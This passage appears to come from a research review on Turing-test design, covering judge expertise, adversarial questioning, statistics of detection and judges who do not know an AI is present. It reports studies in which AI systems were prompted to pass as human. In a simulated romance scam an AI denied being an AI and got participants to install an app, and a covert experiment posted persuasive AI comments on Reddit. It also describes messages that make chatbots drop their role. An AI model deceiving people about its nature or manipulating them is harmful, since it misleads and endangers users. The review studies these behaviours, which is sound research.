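Three failures to find an effect look convincing until one asks what each study could have found. A judge's score over a few games is mostly luck. Suppose that true accuracy averages 60 per cent and has a standard deviation of ten points across judges, and that knowledge has a correlation of 0.5 with true accuracy, which would be a strong relationship. With m verdicts per judge, the correlation that researchers would see is about

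0.5 × √[0.01 / (0.01 + 0.23/m)],

where 0.01 is the variance of true accuracy and 0.23/m is the variance from luck. The table gives the number of judges needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

| Study | Verdicts per judge | Visible correlation | Judges needed | Judges in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party test, 2024 | 1 | 0.10 | about 750 | about 400 |
| Three-party tests, 2025 | 4 | 0.19 | about 210 | 126 students, 158 Prolific workers |
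| *Judging the Judges* | 50 | 0.41 | about 44 | 50 |

Only the transcript study had a good chance of finding even a strong relationship, so its result deserves the most weight. But all three studies relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge. If those ratings correlate only 0.5 with real knowledge, the observable correlation in the transcript study would halve to about 0.21, and the study would have needed about 180 judges to have a good chance of detecting it.

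A convenience sample, meaning whoever is easy to recruit, may also vary too little in expertise. Fifty students from one university probably know similar amounts about language models, so comparing the better informed with the worse informed among them gives little evidence of how well a judge would do after five years of studying these models' failures.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test with AI specialists as interrogators. Jones and Bergen proposed one in 2025 to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from AI. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, a news report on the journal version of their study, still lists a test with computer-science experts as future research. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, asked participants in a group test about their field and their experience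 with AI, but the 17 human participants were too few for a useful comparison.

### Heavy users and AI-written articles

The best evidence that some people recognise machines much better than others comes from a reading task. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to decide whether a person or a language model had written nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each batch had 30 human articles and 30 AI articles with the same titles and subtitles. Of the first five freelancers, who varied in background, four did little better than chance, while the fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with experience similar to the fifth's, and all did about as well as the fifth.

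On that first batch, the four judges who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 57 per cent of the AI articles but also about 52 per cent of the human ones. The five heavy users flagged 93 per cent of the AI articles and about 4 per cent of the human ones. In signal detection terms, d′ was roughly 0.1 for the non-experts and roughly 3.2 for the experts. The non-experts were still confident, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average against the experts' 4.4, which is another reason not to rely on what judges say about themselves.

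The five experts then judged four more batches, including articles by a model that most of them had never used and articles that the researchers had tried to disguise. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

"Heavy use" here means using language models for writing. The kind of use matters because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day does not learn which words it overuses, or that it tends to end articles on a vaguely hopeful note. The four non-experts included people who used the models for other things, and the San Diego question about how often people talk to chatbots would have grouped them with people who used the models for writing.

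Nine freelancers is a small sample, and other studies of readers give very mixed results. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres and found an average accuracy of about 59 per cent. Age did not affect accuracy, though other personal characteristics did. The descriptions that readers chose to justify their verdicts, such as monotony or lack of coherence, had very little relation to whether they were right. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators working on texts in nine languages were right 87.6 per cent of the time on average. Differences in the readers or the texts could explain the gap. The earlier studies reviewed in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) differ in genre, language, population, model and almost every other respect, so we can only guess why their results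 disagree.

### Why long articles and short chats may differ

Text length probably explains much of the difference between Russell's experts and the San Diego interrogators. If every sentence gives the judge an independent hint of equal strength, d′ grows with the square root of the number of sentences. An article might have forty sentences, whereas a witness in the median San Diego game sent about four messages, and the persona prompt included an instruction to keep most messages under five words. Reducing forty hints to four divides d′ by √10, so an expert with a d′ of 3.2 on articles would have about 1.0 in a chat. An interrogator with a d′ of 1.0 is right 76 per cent of the time in a three-party test. That would be better than the San Diego interrogators managed against any persona, but much less accurate than one error in 300.

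This calculation is rough. A five-word reply probably gives weaker evidence than a full sentence, which would make the expert's d′ in a chat lower than 1.0. But the sentences of an article are not independent, because a writer's habits repeat, so shortening the text may lower d′ by less than square-root scaling implies.

Articles and short chat messages also contain different clues. Russell's experts looked for overused words such as "testament", quotations that all sounded alike and tidy conclusions. One noticed the names that models give to invented people, and 63 per cent of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah. A judge can't use these clues when a chat partner who claims to be nineteen answers a question about lunch in three words.

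One of the five experts caught between 87 and 100 per cent of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17 per cent of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model that used more contractions and slang. The expert took informality as a sign of a human author. When the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the signs that the experts had listed, the same person caught none. The other four still caught between 87 and 100 per cent of those articles, so some heavy users can recognise AI text even when a prompt hides the usual signs, at least over several hundred words. It is unknown whether any of the four could recognise a machine over eight messages.

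### Mastery of the role

Long before language models could play imitation games, sociologists used them to test whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group. The judge is a member, and passing depends on the outsider's fluency and on how well members can describe what distinguishes the group. Language was consistently the best clue in these games.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried the method on ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected Finns to recognise the model, because models have relatively little Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Each judge sent questions to a human and to the model and saw both answers side by side. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count.

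The judges' knowledge of Finnish misled them. Sixteen judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human, in a total of 23 rounds. They were right in 2 rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. They could recognise colloquial Finnish, but they wrongly believed that a language model couldn't write it. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, though they ended up less confident. They also did better when they relied on what they knew of language models' limitations, but this happened in only 24 rounds and the advantage could be due to chance.

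In this case insider knowledge helped only when combined with technical knowledge, much as Colby and Hilf had supposed in describing their ideal judge. Insiders can still have an advantage where experience is harder to imitate than vocabulary. Segersven and Henttonen cite a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which a language model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

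Skill with language is not enough to identify machine-generated text either. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 translators three short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT and one by a person. The average ratings were inconclusive, but 16.2 per cent of the translators distinguished the synthetic stories from the human one, more than chance would explain.

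### Shared background with the witness

In the San Diego three-party tests, students were better than Prolific workers at recognising every machine. With the persona prompt, the 20-point gap for LLaMa-3.1 is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gap for GPT-4.5 could easily be. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use shared knowledge, such as campus slang and places to eat.

Shared knowledge of the campus may not be the whole explanation. Students also did better against ELIZA, a 1960s program that judges can recognise without knowing the campus. That gap is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, the students may have paid more attention. The researchers had also given the models some of the students' common ground, including the current list of psychology courses. The students' human witnesses were students too, so perhaps the judges were no better at recognising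 machines and the witnesses were better at convincing fellow students that they were human. Separating these explanations would require students to interrogate Prolific workers and vice versa, but the studies never mixed the two groups.

Judges with a shared background may also share beliefs about AI, right or wrong. In *Judging the Judges*, readers and interrogators from the same student population agreed on 68 per cent of verdicts, compared with 55 per cent in an earlier version that drew them from different populations.

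Friends of the person being imitated are an extreme case of expert judges. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the system and the real person together, and picked the real one in 13 of 20 rounds. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 82 per cent, so they may have been guessing or may have been fairly good. In another ten rounds, the system competed against a friend impersonating the researcher, and interrogators chose the system seven times. The rules discouraged the most useful questions, such as what someone gave you for your last birthday, which removed much of a friend's advantage.

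Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular person. Current imitation methods failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. This is the clearest evidence that knowing the person being imitated helps judges, though in most tests a machine only has to pass as human, not as a particular person.

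### Can detection be taught?

Practice alone helps judges very little. Rathi and colleagues' readers did not improve over 50 transcripts. They received no feedback until the end, so they could not find out which of their ideas were wrong. The learning effect in Kalashnikova and colleagues' data was between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent.

Russell's heavy users also got no feedback during the experiment, but their work had in effect given them years of it. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts knows that ChatGPT wrote them, and so sees thousands of correctly labelled examples.

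Explicit instruction may be a quicker way to learn to recognise machine text. In *From Intuition to Calibrated Judgment*, Park and Han (2026) had three linguistically trained readers judge Korean texts, first by intuition and then with a scoring guide that made them justify each score. Their majority verdict became more accurate, but the study had three readers and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier texts. Russell and colleagues turned their experts' tips into a similar guidebook, but they gave it to language models, so it isn't known whether it would have helped the four freelancers who were guessing. They think their experts could have improved by learning from one another, since each tended to watch for different signs.

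### Who should judge?

Turing wanted an "average interrogator" in 1950 and a jury without expertise about machines in 1952. Lay judges also make practical sense if the worry is that a program will deceive people on dating sites or in customer service chats, because a panel of AI researchers would underestimate how often it deceives the users of such services. But results can differ between groups of lay judges. The San Diego tests used students and Prolific workers, and LLaMa-3.1 won fewer than half its games against one group and nearly two thirds against the other. Neither group necessarily resembles, for example, the pensioners whom a fraudster would target.

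The argument for using expert judges is that a machine is indistinguishable from a human only if no judge can reliably tell them apart. An average over lay judges can hide one who can. If one judge in ten is right 95 per cent of the time and the other nine are guessing, the group is right 54.5 per cent of the time, and most studies would report that judges couldn't tell. Farrell's translators may be a real example, since their average result was inconclusive but a minority could distinguish the stories.

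Finding an expert judge takes two stages. If a hundred judges guess in ten games each, about one will get nine or more right by luck, so the organiser has to test the apparent expert again on new games. Russell and colleagues did the equivalent when they identified their experts on one batch of articles and then gave them another 240.

The usual objection to expert judges is that their standard changes over time. Experts learn the patterns typical of current models, so a machine that passes this year might fail next year without having changed, and results from different years aren't comparable. Expertise also goes out of date. One of Russell's five experts, who relied heavily on words ChatGPT often uses and had never used Anthropic's Claude, caught only 80 per cent of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in the same batch.

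I don't think this objection favours lay judges as much as it seems to, because the lay standard moves as well.

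## Does questioning that tries to expose the machine work better than ordinary conversation?

An interrogator who knows how language models fail may still not identify one if they never ask the questions it fails on. Most interrogators in the San Diego tests talked about ordinary things, which chatbots handle well.

Questioning is adversarial mainly because of the interrogator's goal. Someone making conversation asks about the weekend to be friendly and accepts any reply, while someone trying to expose a machine asks the same question to get a claim that can be checked. If the reply mentions a film, the interrogator asks which one it was, who else came and why they chose it. Much of the benefit comes from these follow-ups, because inventing one plausible detail is easier than keeping six consistent. An adversarial interrogator also drops a topic when the answers could have come from anyone.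 This takes effort, and participants on a flat fee earn the same if they guess.

The human witness can make the interrogator's job easier or harder. In Turing's 1950 game, the witness was supposed to help the interrogator. The test in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* paid the interrogator and the witness 50 cents each, plus another 50 cents each if the interrogator identified the machine. Players of Human or Not had no such reason to cooperate, and some deliberately imitated a chatbot, which makes good questions of little use.

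### What interrogators asked in San Diego

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* categorises the interrogators' strategies, and a game can fall into several categories. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, probed the witness's opinions, feelings and other social or emotional qualities in 50 per cent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

Judges may not have lost much by neglecting knowledge questions. A language model can answer most of them, so it would give itself away by answering too well, and a prompt can prevent that. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the GPT-4 witness in the earlier two-party test was told to be bad at maths and to admit to not knowing much. Jones and Bergen concluded from that test that style and social and emotional factors mattered more for passing than intelligence in the traditional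 sense. In UC San Diego's summary of the three-party test, Bergen similarly said that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would.

Interrogators were most accurate in the few games where they either said something strange to see how the witness would react or tried to make the program drop its role. Both strategies probably work because chatbots are trained to be cooperative and may go along with a message that would make a person ask what was going on.

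These results don't show that such questions cause accurate verdicts, because interrogators chose their own strategies. Someone who bothers to invent an odd remark probably also reads the answers more carefully. An interrogator who already thinks one witness is a machine may also send a strange message only to confirm it. And some machines may prompt odd remarks. ELIZA's replies are peculiar enough that interrogators might well respond with odd remarks of their own, and ELIZA is fairly easy to identify whatever they ask.

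Luck also affects the result when researchers pick out the best of many small groups. Suppose interrogators used fifteen strategies in 20 games each, and their true accuracy with every strategy was 50 per cent. Each strategy's score would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the highest of the fifteen scores would average about 69 per cent.

A fair comparison would randomly assign some interrogators to chat and others to try to expose the machine. Jones and Bergen didn't do this, and they left it to future work to test the effects of teaching interrogators strategies and paying them for accuracy.

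*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* comes closest to an experiment. It compared two kinds of test using one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. In the "simple" test, people chatted with a single witness for two minutes. The "enhanced" test was a three-party test lasting five minutes, with a quiz to screen out inattentive participants and the bonus described above. Without a persona prompt, 28 of 41 people were right in the simple test and 27 of 29 in the enhanced one. With a persona prompt, the figures were 18 of 41 and 22 of 31. Chance would rarely produce differences this large.

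But the enhanced test changed the format, length, screening and pay together, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. The simple test also had no human witnesses, so its score measured only how often judges answered "machine", and a judge who always gave that answer would have scored 100 per cent. Some of the apparent improvement could come from a change in how readily judges answered "machine" rather than from greater skill.

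In the same experiment, people with a bonus at stake talked most often about the weather. It was the topic in 11 of the 31 enhanced games against the persona, and 8 of the 11 verdicts were right. For five less common topics, including humour, logic and accusations, five of the six verdicts were right, but one more mistake would have put accuracy on these topics below the average for the test.

### Does it matter who asks the questions?

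An interrogator, unlike a displaced judge, can choose questions, follow up on a suspicious answer and see how long the witness takes to reply. Comparing the two is therefore a way to measure how much these abilities help.

For *Judging the Judges*, Rathi and colleagues had 111 students play 616 two-party games, 395 with a machine as witness and 221 with a human. Most of the machines were GPT-4o under various prompts. Fifty readers from the same student population then gave 2,500 verdicts on the transcripts. The interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time and the readers 60 per cent.

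The interrogators recognised 60 per cent of the machines and 71 per cent of the humans, while the readers recognised 53 and 73 per cent. This gives a d′ of about 0.81 for the interrogators and 0.69 for the readers. The readers also leaned slightly more towards "human", with a c of +0.27 against +0.15. When GPT-4o's prompt told it to write informally and make spelling mistakes, the readers called it human 84 per cent of the time, more often than they did real people.

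The four-point gap in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.387), but that is weak evidence that asking the questions makes no difference. The test statistic was 0.866, which implies a standard error of roughly 4.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from a 5-point advantage for the readers to a 13-point advantage for the interrogators.

The study also doesn't compare adversarial questioning with ordinary conversation. The readers saw the answers to every question the interrogators had asked, so a cunning question would have helped them too, but they couldn't ask their own. They agreed with one another (kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.54) more than with the interrogators (0.43). Perhaps the interrogators were responding to something a transcript doesn't preserve, such as the timing of replies, though it can't have helped them much.

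An earlier version of the study had found a much larger gap between interrogators and people who read their transcripts. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 109 students a sample of 500 transcripts from games played in 2023. The original interrogators had been right 64.8 per cent of the time, and the readers were right 48.6 per cent of the time. Half of the witnesses were human, and the readers recognised 58.2 per cent of those, so they must have recognised about 39 per cent of the machines. Their d′ was therefore about −0.07, which indicates no ability to tell humans from machines.

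The interrogators in that study came through social media, though, while the readers were psychology students, so the 16-point gap could reflect a difference between the two groups. The later study removed that problem, and the gap shrank to four points. Interrogators scored about the same in both studies, but readers scored 60 per cent in the later one, up from 48.6.

Rathi and colleagues suggest that people from the same population have similar ideas about how humans and machines behave. Readers can then make good use of a transcript because it contains the questions they would have asked. If this is right, a transcript would be less useful to someone with different ideas, which is a reason to let judges ask their own questions. But the machines and the conversations also changed between the two studies, so the explanation remains a guess.

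Surprisingly, the 2024 readers did worse on longer transcripts. This may be because the interrogators could end a game early, and probably did so when a witness had given itself away. Short transcripts would then contain more giveaways, while long ones might just come from games in which the interrogator had found nothing.

### What an ideal interrogator could do

Mathematics gives a firmer reason to expect interaction to help, at least for a perfect interrogator. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, starts from a finished text that came either from a human or from an AI, with equal probability. Take every possible text, find the difference between the probability that the human would write it and the probability that the AI would, ignore the sign, add all the differences together and halve the total. The result is the total variation, TV. It is 0 if the two sources behave identically and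 1 if no text could come from both. Even a detector that knows all these probabilities must make errors at a rate of at least

½ × (1 − TV).

A detector can't improve on this limit for a given text, but an interrogator can get a different text by asking different questions. Each questioning strategy produces its own set of possible transcripts and its own TV, so the ideal interrogator picks the strategy with the largest TV. Adaptive strategies, in which each question can depend on the answers so far, include every fixed list of questions as a special case, because the interrogator can ignore the answers. The best adaptive strategy is therefore at least as informative as the best fixed list with the same number of questions.

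Questions that depend on the witness's earlier answers can be much more informative than a list written in advance. Suppose human and machine witnesses claim to live in one of ten towns, each equally often. Asked an obscure question about the town they named, humans get it right 90 per cent of the time and machines 40 per cent. Asked about any other town, both do equally badly. If the interrogator asks where the witness lives and then asks about that town, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine answers is 0.5, and the interrogator can be right 75 per cent of the time. With a list written in advance, the second question is about the right town in only one game out of ten, so TV falls to 0.05 and the best possible accuracy to 52.5 per cent.

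Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, a computer science procedure in which a verifier questions a prover who claims to have some knowledge or ability. Each good answer makes it less likely that the prover is merely lucky. In the comparison, the judge is the verifier and the witness is the prover. Shieber, the former Loebner referee, offers this as an analogy and does not claim that a Turing test is a formal proof.

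If a machine can reply sensibly to only half of all possible questions, the probability that it will reply sensibly to more than three quarters of k randomly chosen questions is at most e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows. But the interrogator in a median San Diego game sent each witness only about four messages, and the machine would reply sensibly to at least three of four random questions 31 per cent of the time.

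Shieber's verifier and Schnell's ideal interrogator would choose different questions. Suppose a machine gives a non-human answer to 2 per cent of all questions. Ten questions chosen at random have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of these, while an interrogator who knows the weak spot needs only one question. Random questioning is useful for estimating how much of human conversation the machine can manage, and adversarial questioning for finding anything it can't.

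Small talk covers a narrow range of topics, so it is a poor sample of conversation. It is also a poor way to expose a machine, because chatbots have had plenty of practice at it.

Unlike an ideal interrogator, real interrogators don't know how likely a human or a machine is to give a particular answer, and they often misread the answers they get. *Judging the Judges* gives two examples from interrogators who reported being 100 per cent confident. One decided that a human witness was a machine, partly because the interrogator thought nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a party. The other took GPT-4o for a human because it used abbreviations such as "hbu".

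Interrogators also have little time. In a five-minute three-party test, they must divide their time between two witnesses, and Temtsin and colleagues mention that a chatbot can use up some of that time by writing long replies.

Schnell's result compares the best adaptive strategy with the best fixed list of questions, so it doesn't show that letting people improvise always helps. A mediocre improviser can easily do worse than a good list. A designer with lay judges might do better to give them some tested questions and let them follow up as they like.

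### Why did some tests catch the machine nearly every time?

In two small three-party tests reported in 2025, interrogators identified the machine in at least 90 per cent of games. Temtsin and colleagues ran the more careful one, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. They excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments, following Turing's 1952 rule against experts. Each interrogator practised on the software beforehand, sat in a separate room with one laptop for each witness, and could take as long as necessary. Of the 37 interrogators, 36 identified the machine.

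Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original man-and-woman game, in which interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. By the scoring rule that Copeland attributes to Turing, GPT-4-Turbo failed badly, because interrogators were wrong in 57 per cent of the man-and-woman games and 3 per cent of the games with the machine.

Restrepo Echavarría reported that interrogators in the other test identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. The participants were teachers and students without AI expertise, who chatted over WhatsApp. Giunti's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025) disputes the conclusion that the model failed. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the published account leaves out whether interrogators held the two chats at once or one after the other. It's also unclear whether the stated seven minutes covered one chat or both.

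Giunti also argues that nine out of ten is weak evidence, and the arithmetic supports this. Guessing would give nine or more right answers only about 1 per cent of the time, so the interrogators were evidently not guessing. But interrogators with a true accuracy of 70 per cent would get nine or more right about 15 per cent of the time. Ten games therefore can't rule out that ChatGPT-4 would meet the 30 per cent threshold that Warwick and Shah take from Turing.

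The table sets these two tests beside some of the San Diego results.

| Test | Machine | Instructions to the machine | Time limit | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Student persona, formal language | None (median game 12 minutes) | 97% |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | A single prompt | "7 minutes" | 90% |
| San Diego, both groups | GPT-4o | Short prompt | 5 minutes | 79% |
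| San Diego, both groups | GPT-4.5 | Persona prompt | 5 minutes | 27% |
| San Diego, Prolific workers | LLaMa-3.1 | Persona prompt | 5 minutes | 35% |
| San Diego, Prolific workers | LLaMa-3.1 | Persona prompt | 15 minutes | 44% |
| San Diego, Prolific workers | GPT-5 | Persona prompt | 15 minutes | 41% |

The model and its prompt probably account for most of the gap between 97 and 27 per cent. Interrogators in the San Diego test identified GPT-4o 79 per cent of the time, even with five minutes and small talk. GPT-4o is about the same age as GPT-4-Turbo and had no persona in that test. That leaves the 18 points between 79 and 97 per cent unexplained, which is more than chance would easily produce.

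The Canterbury prompt may explain some of those 18 points. It included instructions for GPT-4-Turbo to make frequent grammatical errors, but also to use formal language, write no more than two sentences and seldom ask questions back. Formality was one of the most common reasons San Diego judges gave for deciding that a witness was a machine, so the instruction to be formal made the model easier to identify. The San Diego persona used slang, which made it harder to identify. In Restrepo Echavarría's test, the interrogators said they recognised the machine because its answers were more intelligent than the human's, and a prompt can hide that too.

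Extra time probably contributes less. The cleanest comparison is LLaMa-3.1, which played Prolific workers with the persona prompt in both the shorter and longer games. Tripling the time raised the workers' accuracy from 35 to 44 per cent, still below chance. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in the longer games because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model, so the effect of extra time can't be separated from the effect of changing models.

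Temtsin and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a game and the accuracy of the verdict. But only one interrogator misidentified the machine, so their data could hardly have shown such a relationship for verdicts on the machine. Interrogators also chose when to stop, so a game with an obvious machine would have been short.

The setting may also have mattered. People who have come to a laboratory, met an experimenter and practised the task are likely to take it more seriously than people doing online studies at home, and no published comparison separates this from the other differences. After a warm-up that covered only the software and how to record a decision, 36 out of 37 interrogators succeeded, so ordinary people don't seem to need coaching in adversarial questioning against a poorly disguised machine. No published test shows whether coaching helps against GPT-4.5 or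 GPT-5 with a persona, where small talk fails, which would be more useful to know. Every machine in the table also predates the systems of 2026.

### Are trick questions fair?

The first Loebner contest banned "trickery or guile" partly because none of the programs could have survived it. There is also an objection in principle, which is that hostile questioning measures resistance to tricks. A message that makes a chatbot drop its role works because of how developers train chatbots to follow instructions. It reveals that the witness is a program, but is little evidence of how closely the rest of its conversation resembles a person's. On this view, a developer can improve the score by blocking the tricks without making the machine any more like a human.

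Suppose a certain message exposes the machine in 30 per cent of three-party games and interrogators guess in the rest. They will be right 65 per cent of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). If the developer then trains the model to ignore that message, accuracy falls to 50 per cent and the machine passes, though its small talk has not changed.

The reply is that a person can't stop being a person on request. Most people would be puzzled by such a message or make a joke, so a witness who obeys it has behaved unlike a human during the test itself. Schnell's total variation includes this difference like any other. Turing let his jurors ask anything and let the machine use tricks of its own in reply.

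The reply is convincing for strange remarks, because coping with surprises is part of ordinary conversation and a machine that can't do it is a poor imitation. It is less convincing for messages that work like passwords, which separate humans from machines perfectly until a developer blocks them and are useless to the interrogator afterward. If a designer allows these messages, it makes sense to report separately the games that used them, so readers can see how much of the result would hold after the next update.

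Hostile questions can also mislead the interrogator about the human witness. Some people get annoyed by a bizarre message, some ignore it and some play along, and those who play along may look like an obedient machine. A trick that catches every machine but also makes interrogators mistake many humans for machines could be less useful than a plain question about somebody's job.

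## What changes when judges do not know that an AI may be present?

Judges use trick questions and patient follow-ups when they are looking for a machine, but most people who meet one online are not looking for one. What the organisers tell judges beforehand therefore affects what a test measures.

### Five levels of knowledge

| What the organisers tell the judge | Reasonable starting suspicion | What the test measures |
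|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whatever people suspect in daily life, usually very little | Whether people notice a machine unprompted |
| An AI may be present | Unclear, so each judge picks a figure | Skill, mixed with the judge's guess about how common machines are |
| The exact share of AIs | That share | Skill, from a known starting point |
| Exactly one of two witnesses is an AI | 50 per cent for each | Skill at comparing two witnesses |
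| The partner is an AI | Nearly 100 per cent | How people respond to a known machine |

A vague warning makes results hard to interpret. If one judge takes "an AI may be present" to mean a one-in-ten chance and another takes it to mean even odds, they can form the same impression of a witness but give opposite verdicts.

Judges' initial suspicion also changes as they play. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen excluded 389 of 1,810 games because the interrogators had met AIs in their previous three games, which could happen when nobody else was online. Players' comments suggested they had started to assume the next witness would also be a machine.

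People who are told that they are talking to an AI don't always believe it. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in language models, the researchers introduced the chat partner as an AI. Of 1,060 participants, 90 per cent later said that they thought it was an AI, 8 per cent couldn't tell, and 2 per cent thought it was human.

### Prior suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows why the starting point matters so much. It is simplest with odds. A suspicion of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, and a suspicion of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it comes from machines than from humans, and

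odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio.

Suppose machines are three times as likely as people to repeat a question before answering it. A judge who starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of talking to a machine, and sees this happen, moves to odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Someone who starts at 1 per cent moves to odds of 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent, and will probably carry on chatting. That person would need five independent clues of this strength to think a machine more likely than a human.

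Very good judges are affected too. A judge with a d′ of 3.2, like the heavy ChatGPT users in Russell and colleagues' reading study, who wants to be right as often as possible should catch about 95 per cent of machine texts when half the texts come from machines. If one text in a hundred comes from a machine, the same judge should set a stricter criterion and will catch only about 57 per cent, because flagging more texts would mislabel more human texts than it would catch additional machine texts.

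### Truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks that people usually don't keep a running count of the evidence in the way Bayes' rule describes. Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, proposed that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, Levine writes in IAI's *When to believe lies*, they don't consciously consider whether the other person is honest. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties as possible triggers. The default is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and nobody could check every statement.

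Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, contrast this default state with a Bayesian account, in which people weigh whatever information they have and reach verdicts of "lie" and "truth" by the same process. The two theories differ on weak clues. Five mild oddities add up in the Bayesian account, but a person in the default state lets each one pass without suspicion and is as trusting after the fifth as before the first.

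Yan and colleagues apply the theory to identity, proposing that people presume whoever writes to them is human. A warning before the conversation or a researcher's question after it would be a trigger. But a trigger does not necessarily make people sceptical. In an early experiment that deliberately raised suspicion, Levine found that people still leaned towards believing.

### Studies of people who did not know

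In the best-known covert field study, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. Members of this Reddit forum, which has almost four million, post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the comment responsible. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the AI comments won a delta on 17 per cent of posts, and on 18 per cent when another model had first guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. Comments from a version trained on the forum's past successful comments won a delta on 9 per cent of posts. The rate for human comments was 3 per cent.

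These figures measure persuasion. The only evidence about detection is the team's statement that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but readers could have suspected this without saying so.

Readers on r/changemyview might have done a little better if someone had asked them which comments were AI-generated. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one AI-generated, and asked which was the human one. They were right 61 per cent of the time, a d′ of about 0.4. At that sensitivity, even a text that seems unusually machine-like, two standard deviations beyond the midpoint, is only about 2.2 times as likely from a machine as from a human. By Bayes' rule, it would raise a reader's suspicion from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Even readers with some ability to tell would therefore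 be expected to stay silent on r/changemyview, although the Zurich team used partly different models and much more elaborate prompts.

In the laboratory, researchers can ask participants whether they suspected an AI. Yan and colleagues told their participants only that they would work with other participants. The participants could barely distinguish AI teammates from human ones (their sensitivity was close to zero). However, in groups with two humans and one AI, a statistical model using features of the ten-minute conversations, such as word choice, picked out the AI 95 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. People tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, though speed didn't reliably separate the AIs from the humans in those groups. An earlier experiment with the same kind of hidden teammate, *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), had 212 participants and measured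 how the AI changed the group's reasoning.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam over a week. Participants thought the study was about forming relationships online. They spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners, and didn't know that one was an AI instructed to deny being one. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished. They reported more trust in the AI than in the human partner, who had followed the same plan. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent complied with the AI's request, compared with 18 per cent for the human's. The apps and the pretexts differed, so the gap in compliance may not be due to trust alone.

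Some participants had doubts, but nearly all of them decided that the AI was human. One asked the AI directly and accepted its reply that it was typing between work projects. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which. The participants must have remembered real clues and begun to use them only after the announcement. Truth-default theory predicts this, and so does Bayes' rule, since the announcement raised the odds that a given partner was an AI from very low to even. The researchers instead attribute the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as obvious once you know the outcome, but that can't explain how so many participants picked the right partner.

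People who have not been told that an AI may be present still seem to notice one when the clues are strong. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with animated AI agents without warning them. Afterwards, 80.5 per cent said they had realised within ten seconds, and 1 per cent said they never had. The most common clues were unnatural movement and the voice. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, whereas the usual gap between speakers of English is about a quarter of a second. Participants may have overstated how readily they noticed, because they were asked how long they had taken to realise that they were talking to an AI, which revealed that it was one.

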